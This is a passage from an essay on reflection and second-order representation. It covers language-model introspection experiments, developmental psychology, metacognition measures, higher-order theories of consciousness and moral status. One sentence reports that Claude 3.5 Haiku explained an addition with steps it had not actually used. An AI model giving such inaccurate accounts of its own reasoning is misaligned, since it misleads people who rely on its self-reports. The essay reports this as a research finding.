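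The circuits do somewhat better on the kinds of evidence that would support a second-order representation. Many different concepts affect the same gates in Gemma, so the mechanism generalises to some extent. But the mechanistic studies have only shown these circuits changing answers to questions about injections. They haven't shown a model using the same signal to lower its confidence in a conclusion or redo a calculation. The open models also don't distinguish an intervention from an unusual prompt. The fourth criterion therefore remains unproven. Lindsey's experiment with planted words comes closest to showing a use for such a signal, but the mechanism behind that result is unknown and seems to differ from the one that detects injections.

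### Information that a model doesn't report

Models' answers can also understate what their hidden states contain. Lederman and Mahowald asked models whether they detected a thought after an injection. When the models answered "no", their middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection. Later layers then reversed this. Zou and colleagues mention that Gurnee and colleagues have studied more generally which representations a model can put into words.

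In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in versions of OLMo 3 32B from different points in its basic training. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers injected a pattern into one of them, and then had to say which. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's hidden states. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

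| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion words or parts of words | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the hidden states contained almost all the information needed to answer, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. Cleeremans and colleagues would describe this as knowledge in the system but not for the system. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on 288 labelled examples and the model on none.

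The released base model did well without the later training that Macar and colleagues found necessary for detection. The difference in tasks may explain this. A model that has to pick one of nine sentences can succeed without knowing whether there was an injection, so it doesn't need a tendency to answer "no" by default.

Half of the injections in this experiment were random patterns. The released model must have located at least 79 per cent of them to reach 89.6 per cent overall, even if it located every concept correctly. The models in Zou and colleagues' task almost never located random patterns. Rubin and colleagues altered every word of a sentence and didn't allow the answer "none", which probably made their task easier. But their result shows that a model can locate a pattern that doesn't correspond to a concept.

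Accuracy also depends heavily on the layer where the pattern is injected. The 89.6 per cent is for injection at the network's first layer. When the researchers injected patterns of the same relative strength six layers later, the released model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time. A low score at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model generally can't locate such changes.

The probe's success before training limits what a high score can show. In a separate experiment with untrained networks, the input included no question about altered sentences, but a probe could still find the altered one more often than chance after another 256 words or parts of words. Passing information forward is enough to leave a trace of where the injection was. To report the location, a trained model only has to learn to read that trace, which requires much less than explaining why it gave a particular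 answer or judging whether its reasons were good.

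## Whether reflection comes in degrees

A language model that can identify which of nine sentences a researcher disturbed seems to do a little of what Anna does when she traces her trust in her well to a dishonest laboratory. But one system can reflect more than another in at least five ways, so a single scale is not enough to compare them.

| What varies | Less | More |
|---|---|---|
| How many orders the system can stack | Anna thinks that she believes the water is safe | Anna thinks that Ben suspects that she doubts he will quit smoking |
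| How many kinds of state it can represent | A young child can say what people want, but not what they falsely believe | An adult can also represent guesses, memories and grudges |
| How explicit the representation is | Anna feels that a name is about to come to her | Anna thinks "I know that name" |
| How accurate it is | A shopper is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings | A pilot knows how often her calculations go wrong |
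| How freely it enters into reasoning | A network can use its assessment of an answer only to place a bet | Anna can use her doubt about the test to withdraw other conclusions |

These five don't have to increase together. Suppose Clara writes detective novels and can easily keep track of what the butler thinks the widow suspects the doctor knows. In a pub quiz, though, she is as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones. Her friend Dan can't follow her plots past the second layer of suspicion, but when he says he is certain of an answer, he is nearly always right. Clara can track more orders of representation, while Dan judges his own knowledge more accurately, and there is no obvious way to weigh one ability against the other. We can say that one system reflects more than another overall only if it does at least as well on all five counts and better on at least one.

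### Karmiloff-Smith's levels of redescription

A pianist who has just learned a piece can often play it only from beginning to end. Later she can start in the middle, stress a phrase or improvise on the theme. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith used this example to explain representational redescription, her idea that people first store a skill in a form that only lets them carry it out, and then recode the same knowledge in forms they can use more widely. *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) describes three levels.

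| Level | What the learner can do with the knowledge | For example |
|---|---|---|
| I (implicit) | Use it in the original task | Play the piece straight through, perhaps louder or softer |
| E1 | Use parts of it in other ways, without being able to put it into words | Start from any bar |
| E2/3 | Think about it consciously, and perhaps put it into words | Explain why the last phrase should slow down |

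Each new form is added to the old one, so the pianist can still play without thinking. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, stresses that for Karmiloff-Smith, success rather than failure sets off the recoding. A child who already uses French articles correctly may start to say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", to distinguish it from "un mouchoir", "a handkerchief". Later she drops the extra word and sounds just as she did at the start, but she is now using a different kind of knowledge.

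Karmiloff-Smith also asked children to draw a man who doesn't exist. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, invents a typical child, Paloma, who at first can only run through her usual routine for drawing a person. Later she can leave out a leg, and later still she can swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith would say that Paloma has recoded her routine so that its parts are available separately. Abrahamsen suggests instead that Paloma had a concept of legs all along and has learned to use it to find the matching part of the routine and skip it. On this account, she has gained new ways of using old representations but no new ones.

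Abrahamsen sees a difficulty for her own account. If the new processes are general, children should improve in every subject at once, but Karmiloff-Smith thinks each subject develops separately. In Karmiloff-Smith's data, however, children reached the first level at three to four years, the next at five and the last at six to seven in several subjects, which looks more like a shared timetable than she allowed.

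In 1993 the philosopher Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that simple neural networks never leave the first level. A network may learn a task well, but its knowledge is spread across its connections, and it cannot pick out one part and use it for something else. McClelland had trained a network to judge which side of a balance would go down. Like children, it first used only the number of weights and later took account of their distance from the middle. Karmiloff-Smith told him that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but left out the redescription.

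Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a system might copy a trained network and remove the least useful units from the copy. The original could keep doing its old job, and the smaller copy might be easier to use elsewhere. Abrahamsen doubts that this would work, because children seem to copy and alter single pieces of knowledge, and pruning a whole network doesn't isolate a piece. For example, many six-year-olds who know what a mother is will pick out a grey-haired woman as a grandmother, without realising that a grandmother has to be the mother of a parent. Abrahamsen also doubts that pruning would separate the steps of a procedure if the network had merged them.

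Later work has made some progress. Brook trained networks that add units as they learn. Learning one task sometimes helped them with another, though a further study suggested that this depended on how similar the inputs were. McClelland describes a design by Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity sets the connection strengths of a second network. Since the pattern is available to the rest of the system, another network can learn to change it, such as by turning a strategy for winning a card game into one for losing it. After training on some games, the network could do this for others. But McClelland points out that Lampinen arranged the recoding himself, whereas a child does it unprompted.

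Language models are hard to place in the scheme. They can describe their own working in words, which should put them at the highest level, but when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had done an addition, it included steps it hadn't used. It seems to have had implicit knowledge of how to do the sum and, separately, a fluent account of how people do sums. Being able to talk about a skill is therefore poor evidence that a system has redescribed it.

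Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, thinks that redescription may depend on language. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had suggested the reverse, that people can learn language because they can already redescribe what they know, an ability that some other mammals may share. Dennett imagines a child whose mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child starts to repeat the words near stoves, barely understanding them. The words become labels that she can recognise, store and compare, much as someone searching shoeboxes can tick each one to avoid opening it twice. In time she can use labels without saying them aloud. A dog, which has no such labels, can tell cats from other animals, but it "cannot consider its concept" of a cat or wonder whether it knows what cats are.

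Dennett calls these ideas hunches, and allows that children may be born with some tendency to label things. Even if he is wrong about language, his dog example is useful because it separates recognising cats from thinking about one's own concept of a cat, which requires second-order representation. Most redescription, like the dog's recognition of cats, doesn't require it. When the pianist starts from the middle, she is thinking about the music, and Paloma is thinking about legs. Like a portrait painted from a photograph, their new representations derive from older ones without being about them. Karmiloff-Smith's levels measure how widely somebody can use what she knows, and only the highest comes close to reflection.

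### One sentence, made more explicit

*A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (Dienes and Perner, 1998) provides a scale that leads from first-order to second-order representation, along which the same piece of knowledge can become more explicit in steps. A system represents a distinction explicitly if its internal states differ in a corresponding way. For example, a device that goes into one state for cats and another for dogs explicitly represents the difference between cats and dogs. But it has no separate states for *this* animal and *that* one, so it conveys only implicitly that the cat is the animal in front of it.

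| What the system represents explicitly | What the step adds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | A property | Responding in one way to cats and in another to dogs |
| "This is a cat" | A particular thing that has the property | Keeping track of which animal is the cat |
| "It is a fact that this is now a cat" | Truth and time | Telling real cats from pretend ones, or the present from the past |
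| "There is knowledge of the fact that this is a cat" | The attitude | Treating what one has as knowledge and not, say, a guess |
| "I know that this is a cat" | The owner | Ascribing the knowledge to oneself |

Subliminal perception illustrates the lowest step. If an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for someone to notice, she becomes more likely to mention butter when asked to name milk products, but she can't say which word it was. Dienes and Perner suggest that she represents "butter" without representing that there was any particular word with that meaning.

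On their account, a system that represents something at one step must also represent everything at the steps below. For example, nobody can represent that it is a fact that this is a cat without representing the cat. There are exceptions at the lower steps in games with words, where a person can point to the right animal without saying "cat", but she still has to represent which animal is a cat to point correctly.

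Second-order representation begins at the fourth step. To represent an attitude of knowing, a system has to represent its own representation and ascribe four features to it: that the system possesses it, that it is accurate, that the system takes it to be accurate, and that it came about in a reliable way. The system must ascribe the first feature before it can ascribe the other three, but it can ascribe some of those without the rest. Anna can recognise that she has taken her belief about the well to be accurate while denying that it came from a reliable source and leaving open whether it is true.

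Dienes and Perner think that a person who has reached the third step can often take the last two easily. From her point of view, whatever is a fact is also something she knows, so she can go from "it is a fact that this is a cat" to "I know that this is a cat", much as in Byrne's rule for self-knowledge. The move still requires a concept of knowledge, and a system without one could stay at the third step however many facts it gathered.

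In a comment on this theory, the philosopher Brinck objects that some practical knowledge is neither clearly implicit nor clearly explicit, because a person may have access to it and control it voluntarily without having the concepts we would use to describe it. If so, access and control don't always increase with explicitness. The objection is weaker against the idea that representing one's own attitude is a distinct step, since a person can control a skill without representing it at all.

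### Stacking one attribution on another

In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall published a study of how many attitudes people can keep track of at once. They gave 77 undergraduates stories about social situations and asked what one character thought another wanted, believed or suspected. The students did well with up to four levels of these nested attitudes and much worse with five, although they had little trouble with comparably long chains of plain facts. Forty-six of the students also completed a questionnaire about why things happen to people. Those who made more mistakes about characters' thoughts were more inclined to blame other people when something bad happened.

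Later estimates of the limit vary widely. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* confirms an earlier finding that people can follow up to seven levels. But Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023), suspected that the existing tasks overstated people's ability. Participants got 80 per cent of the fifth-level questions right on the original tasks but only 17 per cent on revised ones. A second group, also given the revised tasks, got 15 per cent, which rose to 45 per cent when the researchers offered large bonuses, unlimited time and help with a strategy.

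Those people could presumably form the thoughts already, but lost track of them because there were too many to hold in mind. It seems unlikely that a bonus gave them a new concept. Dienes and Perner make a related suggestion in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, that whatever mechanism produces thoughts about thoughts presumably also produces thoughts about those higher-order thoughts. Once a person can manage the first level, the number of further levels would then depend mainly on memory and effort.

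The number of levels a person can follow is also a poor measure of self-knowledge. Most of the attitudes in these stories belong to other people, and the text contains much of what the reader needs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about as well as people up to four levels and worse beyond that, so experience of language alone might be enough to take a system that far. Anna needs only one level to ask whether her belief about the water is well founded, and being able to follow Clara's plots wouldn't help her ask it any better.

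### Metacognitive efficiency

Psychologists have measured the accuracy of reflection more carefully than its other dimensions. Confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better when the task is easy, so a fair comparison between people has to allow for how well each person does the task.

The earlier example of an animal that declines hard trials shows how they do this. The evidence for one stimulus had a mean of +1 and for the other a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so the animal's d′ is 2.0. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′, which puts confidence on the same scale. It is the d′ that somebody would need for her confidence to be as informative as it is, if she based it on exactly the evidence behind her answers. Suppose Anna's sister Eva does the animal's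 task with a d′ of 2.0, but her confidence is only as informative as we would expect from someone with a d′ of 1.4. Her metacognitive efficiency is

meta-d′ / d′ = 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7

An efficiency of 1 would mean that Eva's confidence made full use of the evidence behind her answers. At 0.7, some of that information is lost. The table compares her with someone who does the task equally well but has an efficiency of 1. Both get 84 per cent of their answers right and say they are sure of 82 per cent of the correct ones.

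| | Efficiency 1.0 | Efficiency 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, when right | 82% | 82% |
| Sure, when wrong | 42% | 57% |

Even accuracy can be measured on more than one scale. A third person with a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.0 has an efficiency of 1.0, so she makes better use of her evidence than Eva. But Eva's meta-d′ is higher, so her confidence is a better guide to whether she is right. Someone choosing a witness should therefore prefer Eva, though a researcher studying how people assess themselves might be more interested in the third person.

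These measures are also somewhat unstable. In 2025 the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev assessed 17 measures of metacognition on existing data. All were valid, and two halves of the same person's data gave very similar scores. But scores from different days often didn't agree well, and many measures still depended strongly on how well people did the task, even though a ratio like this is supposed to remove that effect. A difference between two groups in one experiment may well be real, but it is much riskier to conclude from one session that Eva is generally worse than her neighbour at judging her own answers.

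A more basic reason not to treat metacognitive efficiency as a measure of reflection is that it measures how good monitoring is, with or without second-order representation. The animal with the cut-off has an efficiency of exactly 1 because the same number determines both its answer and its willingness to answer. It has no representation of its uncertainty, yet it scores higher than Eva, who can think and talk about hers.

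### The case for a threshold

Explicitness, depth and accuracy all vary, then, though explicitness varies in steps. It is a further question whether the ability to form a second-order representation in the first place comes in degrees. The case against that is short:

1. A second-order representation attributes something to a representation, for example that it is a belief, that it is false, or that it came from a guess.
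2. A state that attributes things only to the weather isn't second-order, however detailed or accurate it is.
3. A state that attributes even one thing to a representation is second-order, however crude or mistaken it is.
4. Nothing comes between attributing no such thing and attributing one.
5. So a system either can form second-order representations or it can't.

The second and third steps are persuasive, because knowing more about the world doesn't add up to thinking about representations as representations. A weather forecaster could improve her forecasts for forty years without ever thinking about a forecast as a forecast. A child who thinks "Maxi is wrong" is already thinking about a belief as a belief, even if she is mistaken about Maxi.

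The fourth step is less secure because it assumes there is always a definite answer about what a state attributes to what. There usually is one for sentences, since we know what the words mean. But for states of a brain or a network, we have to work this out from what the states do, which can leave room for doubt.

### Taking reflection apart step by step

Tomasik tries to show that there is no such line by starting with a reflective mind and simplifying it. He is mainly concerned with consciousness, but he concludes that self-reflection comes on a continuum too. His argument runs roughly like this:

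1. Start with the process by which a human brain reflects on itself.
2. Remove parts of the brain that this process doesn't need, one by one, like blocks from a Jenga tower.
3. Then simplify the process itself, by replacing several complicated steps with a slightly simpler one.
4. Carry on until all that remains is a short program that prints a question about what it is like to see red and computes a yes-or-no answer with a rudimentary function.
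5. No single change seems large enough to turn a reflective system into an unreflective one.
6. So self-reflection fades gradually, and even the short program has a little of it.

The comparison with Jenga counts against his argument. The blocks are all about the same size, and players remove many of them with no visible effect before one more makes the tower fall. Small changes to a system can add up to a sudden change in what it does, so the fifth step doesn't follow from the changes being small. We would need to know which parts of a reflective process the rest depends on.

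Even if there were no sudden change, the short program might not reflect at all, because a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either side. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time doesn't become bald at any particular strand, but he is clearly bald when he has none left. Tomasik's view that every system reflects to some degree depends on his separate argument that any effect can count as a thought about its cause, and that argument leaves out the possibility that a thought is wrong.

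He also grades reflection by the complexity of the process and of the mind it reflects on. Complexity seems the wrong measure. A 3-Lisp program has second-order representations by Singh and colleagues' definition, and Smith could run its whole tower of processors with about 50 lines of code. A weather-forecasting program may have a million lines and represent only the weather. Complexity affects how much a system can do with its second-order representations more than whether it has any.

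### Dennett's plateaus

Tomasik cites Dennett in support, quoting a 2017 description of him by the journalist Joshua Rothman. According to Rothman, Dennett thinks that animals "sort of" have selves, that brains contain many subsystems that "sort of" know and decide things, and that layers of these subsystems build up to the real thing without any sharp border.

But Dennett doesn't think that gradual change rules out important differences in kind. Replying to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) says he wants to keep gradualism while "marking plateaus that signify major transitions". He rejects sudden leaps in evolution. He also rejects the idea, which he finds in Darwin and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that more of the same simple learning could lead all the way from fish to people. The dog in his example, which can't consider its concept of a cat, is on a lower plateau than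 a child who can.

Dennett's gradualism is partly about history. Multicellular organisms descend from single-celled ones through many small changes, yet we can still tell whether an organism has one cell or many. Similarly, our ancestors may have come to represent their own beliefs by small steps, each useful for some other reason, even if the result differs in kind from what they started with. So gradual evolution is weak evidence that reflection comes in degrees.

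Gradual development is also weak evidence that reflection comes in degrees. The proportion of children who pass false-belief tasks rises smoothly with age, but an average can hide sudden changes. If ten children each switched from always failing to always passing, on different days spread over ten months, the group's average would climb steadily even though no child ever half understood. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to test the same children repeatedly. If a child passed one week and failed the next, or passed when the story was about chocolate but not when it was about marbles, that would suggest either a blurred boundary or an ability she already had but couldn't yet use reliably, and Leslie and Perner would probably disagree about which.

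### Whether forming a thought and using it come apart

An attractive compromise is that there is a threshold for forming a second-order representation, while the representation's scope, accuracy and use vary by degrees. This fits much of the evidence. The four-year-olds who correctly said where Sally thought the kitten was had crossed the threshold, even though they couldn't reason from their answer. People who fail at five levels of attribution crossed it long ago. The shopper who gives the wrong reason for choosing a pair of stockings still has a second-order belief, though a false one.

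The compromise works less well if we take away the uses of a thought one at a time. Anna starts out thinking that she believes her water is safe and that her only reason is the laboratory's result. Suppose that she loses these abilities in turn:

1. She can no longer tell anyone about the thought.
2. She can have such thoughts only about food and drink, and not about people or money.
3. She can no longer work out what else she had concluded from the test.
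4. She can no longer consider that the belief might be false while she still holds it.
5. All that remains is that news of a dishonest laboratory makes her hesitate before she drinks.

After the first two losses, she still has a thought about a belief, though it can affect what she does in fewer ways and has a narrower range. The compromise fits both cases. After the last loss, we can explain everything she does by saying that she has become less sure about the water, so we no longer have a reason to credit her with a thought about her belief. But she mostly lost use, which the compromise was supposed to treat as a separate matter.

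One response is that use is only our evidence for what a state represents. On this view, Anna's thought stopped being second-order at a definite point, even if nobody could tell from her behaviour when. This keeps the threshold sharp, but it needs some other account of what makes a state about a belief. Dretske's appeal to history is the obvious candidate, since a state could keep the function of representing beliefs after losing most of its effects. But that account doesn't exclude the rule that prints "my activations were altered".

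The other response is to accept that how a state is used is part of what makes it second-order. The threshold then remains but is blurred, because a system can use a state as a thought about a belief in one situation and not in another. Of the five losses, the fourth seems the most important, since a person who can't treat a belief as something that might be false has little use for the idea that it is a belief. Someone who could still treat a single belief this way would be above the threshold, though her reflection would have a very narrow scope. The case would be unclear if she did so only now and then, or only when prompted.

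This second response seems better to me than a sharp but hidden line, though it loses some of the neatness that made the compromise attractive.

A threshold for reflection also allows for in-between cases. A being with only the quick system that Apperly and Butterfill propose would fall short of the threshold, because such a being never treats a belief as something that could be false.

A mind that falls short of the threshold isn't always worse at judging its own states. A monkey that declines memory tests it would probably fail may judge its memory better than a person who can describe hers at length but is usually wrong about it. But the person, perhaps unlike the monkey, can find out that she is usually wrong and compensate by writing things down.

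## Reflection, consciousness and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that hurting it wrongs the being itself and not just its owner. Philosophers have tied moral status to reflection in two ways. Some think a mind has to represent its own states to be conscious at all, which would mean a creature without that ability never feels pain. Others accept that such a creature can suffer, but think beings who can assess their own beliefs and desires are persons, and that persons have a higher status than other animals.

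### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

A driver deep in conversation may steer round a parked van and remember nothing about it a minute later. She must have seen the van to avoid it, but she doesn't seem to have seen it consciously. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, this is because she wasn't aware of seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) sets out David Rosenthal's version, in which a person's toothache is conscious if it causes her to think, without conscious inference, that she is in pain.

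The thought is usually unconscious. If every such thought had to be conscious, Anna would need a third-order thought to make the second-order one conscious, then a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Rosenthal's theory therefore requires less than reflection. Anna needs a second-order representation of her toothache, but she doesn't have to compare it with anything or draw any conclusion from it.

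Some experiments fit the theory. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions in which people could tell stimuli apart equally well but reported seeing less in one than in another. This difference was correlated with activity in an area at the front of the brain. When another team later disrupted that area with magnetic pulses, people's awareness of what they saw changed but their performance did not. Rosenthal can say that the first-order seeing stayed the same while the experience faded. But the area may only help people judge and report their experiences.

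The theory also seems to require a great many thoughts. Someone looking at a city from a tower seems to experience many details at once, and it is hard to believe she has a thought about each. Carruthers once proposed that an experience only has to be available to such thoughts to be conscious. He has since given up higher-order theories and now explains conscious experience in first-order terms.

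### Thinking that one is in pain

Second-order thoughts can be false, so Anna might think that she is in pain when she has no first-order pain. Rosenthal accepts that she would then have a conscious pain. He points to dental patients who say that the drill hurts although the nerves in the tooth are dead. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. On Rosenthal's reading, fear and noise had led them to think that they were in pain, and that thought was enough to give them a conscious pain. But their fear may instead have made them imagine pain vividly, or even caused a real first-order pain, just as expecting relief can reduce pain.

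Ned Block objects that pain is awful, but a mere thought about pain shouldn't be. Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg reply that consciousness is a matter of how a person's own mind appears to her, so if she seems to herself to be in pain, nothing is missing from the experience. Rocco Gennaro, another higher-order theorist, says instead that conscious pain also requires the first-order state. That avoids Block's objection, but Anna could then have the same second-order thought whether or not she was in pain.

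Block's objection is hard to set aside for moral purposes, because people want to stop pain because of how bad it is. If the first-order state makes the pain bad, a second-order thought may make it conscious without making it any worse. If the second-order thought makes it bad, Rosenthal needs to explain why this thought hurts when Anna's thoughts about last year's toothache don't.

### Infants and other animals

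The most common objection to higher-order theories runs roughly like this:

1. If a higher-order theory is true, a creature can feel pain only if it can represent its own mental states.
2. Infants and most animals can't do that.
3. So, if such a theory is true, they don't feel pain.
4. But they do feel pain, so higher-order theories are false.

The second step is weaker than it looks for small children. A three-year-old who can't say where Maxi thinks his chocolate is can still say that her knee hurts, and Rosenthal's theory requires a concept of pain, not of false belief. This reply doesn't help with newborns, who show no sign of having a concept of pain.

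Gennaro has suggested several ways animals could have simpler second-order thoughts. An animal might think "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" are its experiences of red and green. But if it has no concept of an experience, its thought could be about the colours instead. The animal might have a simple concept of seeing, but it could manage with only a concept of where someone's eyes are pointing, which isn't a mental state. Gennaro also cites research on animal metacognition, but a monkey may decline a memory test because it expects to lose a peanut, without thinking about its memory.

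Robert Van Gulick suggests that the second-order representation can be implicit in how an experience affects an animal's other states and behaviour. That would be far too broad, because an animal that drinks would implicitly represent its own thirst, and almost every creature with mental states would count as conscious.

Carruthers has questioned the fourth step. People picture an animal's pain by imagining a pain of their own, and because the imagined pain is conscious, they may assume the animal's is too. This could explain some of their confidence that animal pain is conscious. But people also have evidence that doesn't depend on imagination, such as similarities between the brain areas involved in pain in humans and animals.

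### Pleasure and pain that nobody notices

Someone who checks whether she is conscious always finds that she is. The psychologist Susan Blackmore compares this to opening a fridge to see whether the light is on. Tomasik reports that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that people may be conscious only while they wonder whether they are, and that the rest of their experience may have no ethical value.

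Carl Shulman replies with an example in which sleeping in a certain place gives him a strong reward that he never notices and couldn't report. He comes to want very much to sleep there and doesn't want to lose this desire. Shulman denies that the desire must be mistaken just because he didn't notice the reward. Tomasik adds that people work out what they care about by imagining emotions and reflecting on them. Since they can't imagine an emotion in the first person without reflecting on it, they may conclude that the reflection is what matters.

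Tomasik's explanation is plausible, but in Shulman's example, the fact that the reward shapes his behaviour doesn't show that it is a pleasure. A person can pick up a habit of sleeping on her left side without enjoying it. The reward seems to matter only if Shulman feels it, and Rosenthal would deny that he does.

A clearer test is to imagine a drug that removed only a patient's second-order thoughts about her pain. She would still scream and struggle during surgery, and would be terrified of hospitals afterwards. Few people would accept this drug in place of an anaesthetic, although Rosenthal's theory implies that it would work just as well. Their reluctance suggests that they care about the pain itself as well as their awareness of it, but it doesn't refute Rosenthal, since they may simply doubt his theory.

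Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, assume that a creature can suffer without being aware of itself, and ask whether such suffering matters less. Thomas Aquinas and later theologians distinguished a sensitive soul, which people share with animals, from a rational soul, which only people have. This distinction allowed them to treat animal suffering as less important. Browning and Veit answer that suffering matters whenever it occurs, because it matters to the animal that feels it. They add that if suffering counted only in rational or self-aware beings, the suffering of some humans wouldn't count either.

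This is a strong argument against ignoring an animal's suffering because the animal can't reflect, but it doesn't show whether reflection changes how much a creature suffers. Browning and Veit think self-awareness may allow animals to suffer in more ways. Anna, for example, can dread an operation for weeks. But she can also tell herself that the pain will be over by Friday, which a dog at the vet's can't do. A lack of reflection could therefore make suffering lighter in one case and heavier in another.

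### Why reflective agents might have a higher status

Frankfurt made second-order volitions essential to being a person, and many philosophers think that persons have a special moral status. The usual argument for this comes from Kant and his successors:

1. A reflective agent can ask whether her beliefs and desires give her good reasons, and can change her mind accordingly.
2. She can therefore answer to other people for what she does, and ask them to answer to her.
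3. Beings who can hold one another accountable owe each other respect, which forbids sacrificing one of them merely because others would gain more.
4. People owe other animals some consideration, but may sacrifice them for a large enough benefit.
5. So reflective agents have a higher status than other animals.

*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) illustrates the first two steps with a cat that has learned to connect the sound of a tin opener with food. The cat expects its dinner but can't ask whether the sound is good evidence that dinner is coming. Rousse observes that people don't hold such creatures accountable and don't usually credit them with the most demanding rights.

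The third step is the hardest to defend. It makes sense that only someone who can respond to reasons can have duties, but it isn't obvious why she must be able to have duties before others can owe her respect. A baby has no duties, yet most people think sacrificing the baby for a medical experiment would be as wrong as sacrificing its mother.

### Equal persons with unequal abilities

Even among adults, some people judge their own knowledge much better than others, and some resist their cravings better. If reflection gives people their moral status, those who reflect better should apparently have more of it.

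John Rawls argued that equality depends on what he called a range property. A village near the edge of Wales is just as much in Wales as a village in the middle. Similarly, people whose capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life fall within a certain range all have "moral personality" equally. Allen Buchanan also treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone with the capacity to give and respond to reasons has the same status, regardless of how skilled she is at it.

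Rawls shows how people with unequal abilities could share a property equally. But moral status shouldn't depend on a threshold that people chose, as they chose the border of Wales. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises this objection. Wherever the threshold lies, some being falls just short of it, and there seems to be no good reason why such a small difference should matter. Philosophers often reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall people. But a vague zone has edges too, and someone just outside it differs very little from someone just inside.

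The philosopher Shelly Kagan avoids choosing a required level of autonomy by giving some rights to any being with any autonomy, and stronger rights to beings with more. But some people are more autonomous than others, so they would have stronger rights. Treating all beings with any autonomy as equals would be just as awkward. Richard Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. Few people would regard it as the moral equal of an adult human.

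### Beings above the human level

Buchanan thinks that a being who reasoned better than people do would be an enhanced person, not a member of a higher moral category. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there could be another threshold above personhood. A language school puts students with a range of abilities into the same intermediate class, but moves them up if they improve enough. Similarly, everyone within the human range might have equal status, and a being far beyond that range might have a higher status.

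Buchanan also finds it hard to see what a higher status could involve, since persons are already inviolable. Agar borrows an answer from Jeff McMahan, who notes that this inviolability has limits. It might be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a town's nuclear plant if that were the only way to save the town. It could take a much worse emergency to justify sacrificing a higher being.

Buchanan's remaining doubt is that nobody can describe the ability that would give a being this status. Agar says we should expect this, because people can't properly understand reasoning they can't do. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for instance, can work through the main steps of the proof. But people can often say what an ability is without having it. A reader who can follow only four levels of suspicion in a novel still knows what following seven would involve. Agar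 may be right that some abilities are beyond human description, but our failure to describe them isn't evidence that they exist. He also thinks it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours.

David DeGrazia gives a more detailed example of the higher beings, in which genetic enhancement has by 2145 produced people who readily notice how their biology and upbringing incline them to think and act. They are reliably impartial and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They have much of the self-knowledge that the shoppers choosing between stockings lacked. DeGrazia argues that they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals.

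Buchanan could answer that people and enhanced people can both be accountable, and dogs can't. But DeGrazia notes that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite visitors. If people can treat this difference in degree as a difference in status, enhanced people could do the same with their difference from us. DeGrazia is tentatively inclined to give up the idea that moral status comes in levels. On this view, if four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the dog's interests count equally, but the people may throw it overboard because it has less to lose by dying.

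### How large a step a threshold can justify

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* accepts thresholds but argues that crossing one should make only a moderate difference to a being's status, because nobody can justify putting a threshold at one exact level. On this view, any large difference in status between two beings has to come from how far apart their levels are.

Suppose a dolphin has the relevant ability to degree 4, a three-year-old child to degree 6 and an adult to degree 10, and the threshold is 5. The numbers below illustrate how much the interests of each might count.

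| | Dolphin | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large step, then equality | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate step, then equality | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate step, then further increases | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Only the large step makes all humans equal and places them far above dolphins, but it depends on an arbitrary line between the dolphin and the child. With a moderate step, either the adult counts only somewhat more than the dolphin, or the adult counts much more than the child. Since hardly anyone would give up human equality, the paper concludes that we should give up the idea that persons are far superior to other animals.

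A defender of the large step could argue that the line isn't arbitrary, because a mind may change in kind when it can first treat a belief as something that might be false, just as water changes suddenly at its freezing point. The paper considers views on which simpler abilities "click" together in this way, but says their defenders would have to explain why only certain combinations do so. Even if they could, the line would be awkward on Perner's account, because most three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks and so would fall below it along with the dolphin. The defender would also need a further argument to show that a being above the line matters much more.

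Browning and Veit think that personhood comes in degrees, and that different degrees could justify different levels of moral status only if we were willing to make the same distinctions between infants and adults.

### Persons without reflection

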